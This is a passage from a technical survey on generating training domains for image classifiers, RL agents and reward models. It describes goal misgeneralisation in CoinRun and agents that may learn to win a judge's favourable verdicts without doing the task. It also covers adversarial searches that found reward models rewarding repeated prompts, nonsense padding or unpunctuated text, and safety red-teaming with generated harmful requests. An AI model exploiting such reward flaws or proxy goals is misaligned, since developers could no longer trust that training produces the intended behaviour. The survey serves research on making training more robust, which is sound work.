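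Both methods look less effective on the street scenes. With the highway at dawn as the training domain, ordinary training scored 18.7, gradient search 19.7 and progressive expansion 32.2. Gradient search gained one point over ordinary training, compared with six in its developers' own experiment. With the highway in spring, ordinary training scored 35.0 and progressive expansion only 38.5.

### Describing the new domain in words

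Large diffusion models have largely replaced purpose-built generators in recent work. A generator trained on only a few thousand digits or street scenes has no examples of snow to learn from, whereas large diffusion models are trained on images of almost everything people photograph or draw. They learn to remove noise from images step by step, and a text prompt guides the image they generate.

Rathore, B and colleagues (2025), in *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery*, first ask ChatGPT-4o for short scene descriptions covering colours, weather, times of day and locations. The answers include snow, rain, night, beach and forest. InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model, then applies each description to the training images. The network learns to group both familiar and new classes of object, using the original images and one generated domain at a time.

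Rathore and colleagues also hold back some generated domains for validation and give more weight to versions of the network that do well on them. This partly addresses the problem that made V-REx hard to tune on DomainBed, where validation data resembled the training environments. A developer with one environment can test the network before deployment, but only against shifts that the generator can produce. They report better results than adapted versions of existing methods on three data sets.

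Some methods avoid having to preserve a label through an edit. *IELDG* (2025) starts from a map that assigns each pixel to a class, then uses a diffusion model to generate a matching street scene, with prompts from the language model DeepSeek-R1. The map supplies the labels, which are correct if the image follows it. The paper notes that researchers have often neglected the quality of such synthetic images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses a multimodal model to list 512 styles, such as pixel art, and generates eight images in each without specifying a class. A network learns what style looks like from these 4,096 images, which need no class labels.

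Written lists leave out styles that are hard to put into words. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, replace the words with learned vectors. They first learn a vector for each class from the training images. They then learn style vectors one by one, and each new style has to differ from those already in a memory bank. The loss is

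L_class + λ · L_domain,

where L_class is high when the image no longer matches its class, and L_domain is high when its style resembles an earlier one. A larger λ buys more novelty at the expense of the class. Xu and colleagues find that learning more styles makes it likelier that generated images fall close to the boundary between classes. Such images are useful for training, since they show the classifier where the boundary lies, but a slightly larger change would put them on the wrong side of it.

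Papers on these methods have used different data splits, image generators and classifiers, so their reported gains are hard to compare. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic evaluation so far. They rebuilt the leading methods in a single code base and tested them on tasks with few training images, covering common objects, closely related species and multiple visual domains. They found that well-designed prompts, faster sampling and simple rules for filtering the generated images can, in some settings, make existing methods perform better and run faster.

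### When the label does not survive

Volpi and colleagues place an infinite cost on changing a label, but this cost applies to the stored label, which the method copies from the original image. No part of the calculation checks what the altered image shows, so the image can still change class.

Suppose a network has to tell ones from sevens, which differ only in the length of the top stroke. People read the digit as a seven if the stroke is longer than 5 pixels. The original image is a one with a 2-pixel stroke. Suppose also that each added pixel raises the network's loss on this image by 1, and that adding t pixels incurs a penalty of t²/2, weighted by γ. The search then maximises t − γt²/2, which is highest at t = 1/γ.

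| Price γ | Pixels added | New stroke length | What people see | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | One | One |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | One | One |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 | Seven | One |

With γ = 0.25, the method adds a seven to the data and labels it a one. If the data contain 100 real sevens with a 6-pixel stroke and 100 altered images with the same stroke length labeled as ones, the best-fitting network gives each label a probability of one half for these images. It can then only guess on real sevens that it might have classified correctly before.

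A γ that is too large can miss the new domain. If people in another country write their ones with a 4-pixel stroke, γ = 1 produces no examples like theirs, but γ = 0.5 does. The useful range of γ depends on how far away the new domain and the class boundary are. The developer doesn't know the first distance, and the second differs between images. Repeating a small step can also change an image too much. With γ = 0.5, the first round lengthens the stroke from 2 to 4 pixels. If the second round starts from that altered image and the loss still rises at the same rate, the stroke reaches 6 pixels and the label is wrong.

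Diffusion models have a similar control. A common editing method adds noise to the original image and lets the model remove it, with a strength setting between 0 and 1 that determines how much noise is added. As Li, Shi and colleagues explain, a low strength keeps the result close to the original, while a high one brings more variety and more changes in meaning. The range of strengths that keeps the label correct is narrower for closely related classes. A model that draws convincing birds may not draw a Sage Thrasher accurately. If it gives the bird another species' markings, the image still looks realistic, but its label is wrong. Training the model further on real examples of the species can help, though with few examples it may overfit and produce less varied images.

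*Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) provides direct evidence of such damage by comparing three ways of altering pictures. Editing the whole image with a diffusion model produced variety but often changed the parts that identify the class. Cutting out the object and pasting it onto a new background protected the class, but the images looked unnatural. The paper's own method, which treats object and background separately and then blends them with a diffusion model, gave the highest accuracy. This works when the class depends on a region that can be separated from the rest of the picture, but the quality of a written answer doesn't depend on a separable part like this.

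Automatic checks on the label have limits too. Requiring a generator to be able to restore the original image does not by itself preserve the class, because a generator that turned every 1 into a 7 and every 7 into a 1 would be reversible. A classifier would catch that swap, but it was trained on the original domain and may misjudge the images that differ most from it. If it rejects every image it cannot recognise, it also removes correctly labelled examples that would have taught the network something new. Human labelling would avoid this problem but require the labour that generation was meant to save.

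### What a generator can reach

The gradient search explores only image changes that the current network responds to. The loss depends on an image through the network's features, so the gradient is zero in any direction that leaves those features unchanged. This is harmless when the change is irrelevant to the target, but it is a serious problem when the features omit something important, because the search will not produce examples that reveal the omission.

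A learned generator's architecture limits the kinds of domains it can produce. Li, Gao and colleagues mainly use a generator that varies colour and texture, and they would need a different component to move or bend the shapes in an image. They compared their method with RandAugment on photographs with severe artificial damage. RandAugment applies operations chosen at random from a fixed list.

| Method | Average, all damage | Fog | Shot noise |
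|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.2% | 65.9% | 35.4% |
| Gradient search | 58.3% | 68.3% | 36.9% |
| RandAugment | 74.9% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
| Progressive expansion | 77.5% | 69.6% | 81.3% |

The last two methods have similar averages but different strengths. Progressive expansion gained 46 points on shot noise (a grainy speckling) but less than 4 on fog, where the fixed list gained 20. Each method helped most with damage that resembled what it could produce, and neither had a general ability to handle new conditions.

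Accuracy on an unseen domain also depends on the original source data. One test in *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* used MNIST-M as the unseen domain. When the only sources were street numbers and computer-generated digits, ordinary training reached 45.2% accuracy, and adding generated domains raised this to 49.7%. Including real MNIST digits among the sources, with the total amount of training data unchanged, raised the accuracy of ordinary training to 57.1%. The real digits helped more than the generated domains because MNIST-M is made from MNIST digits.

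Large diffusion models can generate a much wider range of domains, but the benefit depends on their training data. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) finds that editing by prompt alone is enough when the model has already learned what the target domain looks like. Otherwise, the developer has to train it on a small set of examples from that domain, which is then no longer unseen. Benchmark domains such as cartoons and sketches are new to the classifier but common on the web, so success on them is weaker evidence about domains that are missing from the image generator's training data.

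*Test-Time Modification* (2025) argues that a list of prompts cannot cover every relevant domain, since the number of domains may be unbounded and words may not capture their full complexity. It instead leaves the training data unchanged and uses the generator to convert each image that arrives after deployment into the style of the training domain. The developer no longer has to guess the new domain in advance, but the conversion must still preserve the image's class, and the generator must model the new domain well enough to convert images from it.

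## How are new environments generated for an agent?

An agent takes many actions in a row, so a new environment has to respond to each one. It also needs a reward function that defines which outcomes count as success, whereas an image generator can alter a picture and keep its label. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and changes its policy to collect more. The agent's return is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less.

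Even with a correct reward, an agent can learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The two goals lead to almost the same behaviour in the training environments but to different behaviour elsewhere. With a flawed reward model, the proxy is in the reward rather than in the agent's behaviour.

### CoinRun

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with varied layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

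When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. More training levels with the coin at the end would not have helped, since "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in those levels. But failures became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

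It is hard to guess in advance which proxy goal an agent will learn. The training algorithm used two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its estimate was highest just before the wall at the end. When the experimenters let the agent walk through that wall, it did so all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic valued being at the wall.

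Some tasks also need more variety than others. In a replication of CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

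### Random, unsolvable and useful levels

Domain randomisation is the standard way to vary training environments. A designer chooses which features can change, such as the positions of walls and goals, and a program draws their values at random from a fixed distribution. Training then maximises the agent's average return across these environments. This works well if the important situations come up often, but random placement rarely produces an elaborate maze, and the distribution is not adjusted to what the agent finds difficult.

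Adversarial environment design instead trains or programs an adversary to choose levels in response to the agent's current performance. The simplest adversary looks for the lowest return. The alternative is to look for the highest regret, defined as

regret = best achievable return − agent's return.

Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the top-left corner of a maze, although its reward is for reaching the cheese:

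| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return picks the third level, where no policy can earn any reward, so the agent has nothing to learn. An adversary that maximises regret picks the second level, which is solvable but which this agent fails. Once the agent learns to find the cheese there, its regret on that level falls to zero, and the adversary has to find another solvable level that the agent fails.

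Domain randomisation would include the second level only as often as its distribution specifies. If 98% of levels were of the first kind and 1% of each of the others, learning the right goal would raise the average return only from 0.883 to 0.891.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested a return-minimising adversary in such a maze. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed poorly even in ordinary levels.

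Regret does the same job here as in Freni and colleagues' method for predictors, where it discounts error that no predictor could avoid.

### PAIRED

To calculate regret, one needs the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), has three players:

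- The adversary builds the level. In the maze experiments, it places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one.
- The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train.
- The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same level.

The protagonist and the antagonist each try every level several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. An unsolvable level gives both the protagonist and the antagonist a return of zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building one.

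The difficulty tends to rise gradually. Suppose the protagonist fails on both a short and a long maze, while the antagonist earns 0.9 on the short one and 0.6 on the long one because it takes more steps. The adversary then scores higher by building the short maze, and longer mazes become the better choice only after the protagonist has mastered the short one.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret if the three players reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond to the protagonist as well as they can. Training several agents at once does not always reach such an equilibrium. The regret estimate can also be too low. If the protagonist and antagonist both head for the corner and miss the cheese, their returns are equal, and the adversary gets no signal that anything is wrong until the antagonist finds the cheese.

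The agents were tested on mazes designed by people, with 10 attempts for each of five training runs. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, agents trained against a return-minimising adversary in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomisation in none. In another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none, so even PAIRED agents failed most of the time in both mazes. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later proposed changes to PAIRED, including bonuses for less predictable behaviour, that brought its performance close to that of methods that store and replay difficult levels.

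These tests measured whether an agent could find its way to a goal in unfamiliar mazes. Unlike moving the coin in CoinRun, they did not separate the intended goal from a proxy goal.

### Why rare levels matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study that separation directly. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall well short of the best return on the true goal. In a "non-distinguishing" level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

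Let α and β be the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the maximum return in each distinguishing level. It achieves the maximum return in the other levels, so its average training return is at most α below the maximum. If any policy within ε of the maximum is acceptable in training, and α is no larger than ε, training can produce this policy. Its average shortfall in deployment is more than βC.

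Suppose α is 1%, ε is 0.02, β is 90% and C is 0.8. The proxy-following policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem proves that training can accept such a policy, but it doesn't prove that training will produce one.

The result is stronger for minimax regret, which means minimising the highest regret an adversary can find. If policies can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε in every level, however rare the level was in the original training distribution. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return under every distribution of levels has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

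The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of its environment. Suppose some levels hide information that the agent needs, so even the best policy has a worst-case regret of 0.4. Minimax training then does not push the agent to reduce regret below 0.4 in other levels, even those where zero is possible. The guarantee therefore allows a shortfall of up to 0.4 + ε in those levels. PAIRED's agents saw only part of each maze, so this limitation applies to them.

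### Tests in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small grid worlds that a program could generate in large numbers:

| Environment | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Mostly non-distinguishing levels | Mostly distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese at a random position |
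| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Training always used the correct reward. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. The final test used 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

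One study compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. The first, PLR⊥, draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores the highest-regret levels for further training. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could move a wall or the mouse's starting point, but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

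Each method was paired with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate compares the agent's current average return with the highest return it has earned in that level. The oracle computes the best possible return exactly. This is possible in a small maze, but even there the program for Keys and Chests checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting objects for each level.

With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until the share of distinguishing levels in training reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in Cheese in the Corner, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle did well in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

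Most of this improvement came from the adversary's choice of levels. In nearly every case, it chose distinguishing levels more often than they appeared in the original distribution, so the agent got more practice where the two goals differed.

The regret-based methods updated the policy with the same number of environment steps but needed extra attempts to estimate regret. In the two cheese environments, this doubled the training time from about 40 to 80 minutes on one graphics processor. Extra time alone does not seem to explain the difference in performance, because in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation with 1.5 billion steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods did with 200 million.

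### Where regret-based training still fails

Every regret-based method except ACCEL with the oracle failed in at least one environment once distinguishing levels became rare enough, even though some remained. PLR⊥ can replay only levels it has already drawn, so it may have too few examples when distinguishing levels are very rare. If there are none, neither PLR⊥ nor the main version of ACCEL can create them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

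Regret was hard to estimate in Keys and Chests, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used the practical estimate. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level, but it usually opens one and has never opened more. Its true regret is 2, ignoring the discount for later rewards, but the practical estimate is close to zero because it compares the agent only with its own best attempt. The adversary may therefore discard the level that would teach the agent the most. Levels with many keys and few chests are especially prone to this, because an agent rarely earns a high return there by chance.

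A policy can also do well on average and still fail in some environments. In Cheese in the Corner, the experimenters kept the walls and starting point fixed and tried 122 cheese positions. The better methods worked for more positions, but some trained policies still failed at certain ones.

### The designer's part

A generator can search only the levels its designer allows. If it can change CoinRun's platforms and enemies but not the coin's position, the proxy goal "go right" has zero regret in every level it can build. The minimax guarantee covers every distribution over the designer's set of levels, but nothing outside that set. Real situations may also fall outside the set if an agent can tell them from generated levels. The designer has to let the generator make the relevant changes, such as moving the coin, but doesn't need to know the proxy goal in advance.

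Using regret also requires a reward that is correct in the new levels. If the maze mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner, a mouse that went there and ignored the cheese would have zero regret everywhere, and more training would teach a cheese-seeking mouse to stop because its regret would be high. Likewise, if a reward model overrates long answers, the adversary would look for prompts where longer answers than the policy's would score higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in distinguishing levels and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual levels. They suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain there.

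### Environments written by language models

Language models can widen the range of environments because they can write new rules, tasks and tools as well as change the settings of an existing game. In one approach, a language model simulates the environment and invents a response to each of the agent's actions. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that these responses are often false, which makes it difficult for training to carry over to real use. In the other approach, a language model writes the environment as a program once, and the program then responds consistently.

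*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its pipeline starts from 100 popular website names, proposes applications such as shops and travel services, and writes ten tasks for each. It then creates a database, fills it with example records and writes the tools that an agent can use to read or change them. If a component fails to run, the pipeline returns the error message to the language model, which tries again up to five times. The pipeline produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, at a cost of about $57 per 100 samples.

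The pipeline's designers still chose to leave gaps by assuming that the user has already logged in and excluding tasks that require clicking through pages. The pipeline also generates its environments in advance, without targeting a particular agent's weaknesses, so in that respect it is closer to domain randomisation than to PAIRED.

A generated environment also needs a way to produce rewards. For each task, a program compares the database before and after the agent's attempt, and a language model uses this comparison and a record of the agent's actions to decide whether the task succeeded. Wang and colleagues use both because a program alone can misjudge an attempt when, for example, a tool crashes or updates only some of the records. One possible verdict is "environment error", which separates a broken environment from a mistake by the agent. But the language model can also be wrong, and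 an agent trained on its verdicts may learn to get favorable verdicts without completing the task.

Wang and colleagues report that agents trained only in these environments generalise to three tool-use benchmarks that the pipeline did not target. *EnvScaler* (2026), which also uses language models to program environments, reports significant improvements on several outside benchmarks. *Agent-World* (2026) tries to stay closer to real use by building its databases and tools from descriptions of existing online services. *Skill2Env* (2026) evaluates its agents on seven benchmarks, including command-line tasks and software repair in several programming languages. It runs each command-line and software repair task only once, so small score differences on these may be due to chance.

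Fixed rules can also generate environments, without a language model. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses such rules to create fictional worlds whose people and facts appear in no real benchmark. The rules determine every fact, so they also determine the correct answers. The paper reports that agents trained to search for information in these worlds also improve at real-world search. The agents cannot have memorised facts that help in the real tests, so any improvement must come from general skills such as breaking up a question and combining information from several documents.

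Success on these benchmarks is evidence of such skills, but it does not show which goal an agent would pursue if two goals that led to the same behavior in training required different actions. CoinRun agents also performed well until researchers moved the coin. An equivalent test might reward a shopping agent for finding the product a customer needs, always list that product first during training, and then change the order of the search results.

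Training an agent in one environment can lower its score in another, even when people built both. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language-model agents in some existing environments and tested them in others. On average, scores in the unseen environments rose by 3.32 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.44 points for one with 7 billion. But training the larger model on BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, cut its score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 28.59 to 10.25.

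The choice of training environments may matter as much as their number. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) find in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that agents tend to do better in unfamiliar domains after training in environments that give them more information to process and require more complex planning. This is a correlation, but it gives designers two properties to aim for when they don't know where an agent will be used. Liu and colleagues also recommend adding small random changes to what the agent observes.

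## How are a reward model's failures found in advance?

Regret-based training can show where an agent fails, but it needs a correct reward in every level. A reward model trained on human preferences may be wrong in new situations, so developers have to look for its errors before a policy exploits them. One approach is to search for answers that the reward model scores wrongly and add them to its training data. The other is to specify which qualities should affect the score and generate pairs of answers that teach the model those qualities.

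### What a preference pair teaches

If annotators preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x, training a reward model R minimises

−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) is the win probability introduced earlier, written in terms of the difference d between the scores. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives the annotators' choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

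The loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. If both answers in every pair have normal punctuation, the data don't show how to score an answer without punctuation. To fill this gap, an extra pair needs two answers that differ in punctuation and a label marking the better one. Methods for extending the data differ mainly in where these answers come from and what justifies the label.

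### Searching with a second reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search method called Adv-RM. It compares the target model's score, R₁, with a second reward model's score, R₂, after rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two reward models tend to agree on answers like those in their training data and may disagree elsewhere, so a large disagreement suggests an unfamiliar answer.

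Reinforcement learning then trains a language model, the adversarial policy, to write answers that get a high R₁ and a low R₂. Its reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

T is the average R₁ that an ordinary language model's answers get on the same prompt. C is large enough that answers below the threshold always get a lower reward than those above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. The next table uses made-up scores, with λ = 10, T = 0 and C = 25, to show why the reward needs both the large λ and the threshold.

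| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High from both models | 1 | 1 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| High from both, very high from the target | 5 | 1 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| High from the target only | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Low from both | −1 | −3 | 2 | 29 | −26 |

Disagreement alone selects the second answer, which may be excellent. A heavier weight on R₂ selects the last one, but the target already gives that answer a low score, so it doesn't reveal a failure. Only the full reward selects the third answer. In an experiment with simulated preferences, the full method succeeded in 92.9% of cases. The success rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold.

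The method keeps answers that the adversarial policy writes during training if their R₁ is above the threshold and their disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations higher than usual for ordinary answers. Each becomes the rejected answer in a new pair. The preferred answer comes from an ordinary language model and has an above-average R₁ for that model. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and then attack the new model in the same way.

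No person checks the new labels. Generated images keep the original image's label, whereas Adv-RM assumes that an answer is bad if the two models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the disagreement with a gold reward, a trusted score used in place of the true target. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for adversarial ones. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large, which supports the strict filter.

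### How often the search succeeds

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked among the best on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the worse answer in a pair. Four annotators judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models also judged the attacks.

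| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human judges found that a policy trained against the same models for three times the usual number of steps produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. Searching with a second reward model is therefore much more effective than maximising the target's score alone.

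The failures were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. Annotators rarely see such answers, so ordinary preference data do little to train a reward model to score them correctly. The 24% in the last column may mean that the attacks also misled the judge, as Bukharin and colleagues suggest. If so, checking generated labels with another language model would sometimes miss mistakes.

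### What retraining achieves

To test the repair, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences, with and without the adversarial pairs, and then trained policies against each model. With the pairs, policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the experiment with simulated preferences, the pairs only slightly improved the best result a policy reached, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later or less severely.

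The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A benchmark of ordinary answers can therefore miss much of the difference between a fragile reward model and a sturdier one.

The method triples the computation needed for training. Ordinary training takes 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round adds 192 for the adversarial policy and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

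Policies did best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more, perhaps because the adversarial answers resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and further rounds helped little.

Adv-RM also misses failures that both reward models share. Suppose both give a long, poor answer a score of 3. The adversarial policy's reward for it is 3 − 10 × 3 = −27, so training moves the policy away from it. In the experiment with simulated preferences, the two models were trained on the same data, and only the order of the data differed. Models like these probably share any bias in the data, such as a preference for length. A second model trained on other data would help only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's.

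Reward models may have more failures specific to one model than failures they share. Attacks transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved and not at all between the two Nemotron models. Developers therefore can't test every reward model with one set of adversarial answers, and each new model needs its own search.

### Does resistance to one search carry over to another?

When a repeated attack fails, the reward model may have few failures left, or it may have failures that the attack cannot find. Bukharin and colleagues measured resistance to attack only with Adv-RM itself. The longer period of useful policy training is indirect evidence of broader robustness, because an ordinary policy maximises the reward model's score without a second model to guide it.

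Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) test this more directly in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model itself to find two kinds of failure. To find good answers that score too low, it starts with a language model trained to write preferred answers. At each step, this model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the partial answer with each one. REFORM picks a token that lowers the score, using an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers that score too high, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

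REFORM alters only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. An altered answer counts as a failure if the reward model scores an altered good answer below the original bad one, or an altered bad answer above the original good one. Pathmanathan and Huang add the corrected pairs to the data and retrain. On one data set, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to unrelated prompts, needed 340,296.

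For the test, a separate language model altered answers in four ways that did not come from REFORM's search: making them wordier, putting harmful words in capitals, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for REFORM than for ordinary reward models or RRM, although REFORM did slightly worse on capitals. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each data set had 512 test pairs, so the drops are about three pairs and nine pairs.

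So exposure to one kind of failure can give some protection against others. But the four changes were fixed in advance, whereas a policy in training would adapt to the reward model's weak points. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim general robustness, because no method can generate every possible failure in text.

REFORM's labels depend on the language models that write the answers. If the model trained to write preferred answers produces a bad one, a low score is correct, and the "repair" trains the reward model to score that answer higher. Pathmanathan and Huang used the generated answers without human labels to save money, but they note that another round of human annotation could improve them.

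### Repairing the policy as well

A reward model's failure is especially dangerous if the policy already produces the answers that the reward model overrates. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases and repairs both models. A language model called the Safety Mentor writes harmful requests by combining a topic, a goal, an assumed role and a style of argument, and writes a harmful answer and a safe one for each request. A judge model then rates how harmful the policy's own answer is, and the reward model's scores show whether it recognises harmful answers.

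| Policy's answer | Reward model's score for harmful content | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Too high | Reward model |
| Harmful | Low, as it should be | Policy |
| Harmful | Too high | Reward model, then policy |

ARES repairs the reward model before the policy, because a policy trained against a faulty reward model can learn the harmful behaviour again. It retrains the reward model on the failures, mixed with general helpfulness data and examples of harmless requests that the policy should answer. It then trains the policy against the repaired reward model.

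The search adapts as it goes. After a success, ARES multiplies the weight of each ingredient of the request by

1 + 0.2 × (judge's score / 5) + 0.2 × min(reward / 40, 1).

The judge's score runs from 0 to 5, so the factor is at most 1.4. A cap on each weight prevents one successful ingredient from dominating the selection. With this adaptation, the repaired policy answered 95% of HarmBench test requests safely, compared with 88% when ingredients were drawn at random.

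Liang and colleagues tested ARES on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. For comparison, they ran the same two-stage repair on 10,800 general safety pairs instead of the roughly 4,000 examples ARES generated.

| Measure | Before | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers on HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe answers on StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
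| Safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Repairing the reward model seems to account for part of the gain. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy, using 3,000 prompts, it answered 86% of the HarmBench requests safely. When they also repaired the reward model, using only 2,000 examples, the policy answered 91% safely. These results come from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed.

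A second round of search on the repaired system exposed a weakness in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. This again measures resistance to the same search. The benchmarks provide better evidence because their requests did not come from the Safety Mentor, but they test the policy's answers rather than the reward model's scores. Liang and colleagues also report that the repaired reward model maintained its performance on RewardBench.

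The Safety Mentor can combine only ingredients that its designers listed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that ARES may miss rare harms, long contexts and non-text material, and that they did not design it to stop attacks that append optimised strings of characters. ARES also cannot learn from a harm that the judge misses. In a check of 100 answers, three human experts agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones.

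Fixing one failure can cause the opposite one. When Liang and colleagues left out the examples of harmless requests, the policy refused 19% of harmless requests instead of 10%. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had a similar problem with their penalty on long answers.

### Specifying what should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that starts from a description of a good answer rather than from the reward model's behaviour. A language model lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. For example, if an answer correctly says that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, changing the number to 90 °C creates a pair that differs in accuracy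 but not in length or tone. Training on this pair, with the original marked as preferred, teaches the reward model to be sensitive to accuracy.

Other pairs teach indifference. Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair counts as a tie. The loss for a tie is

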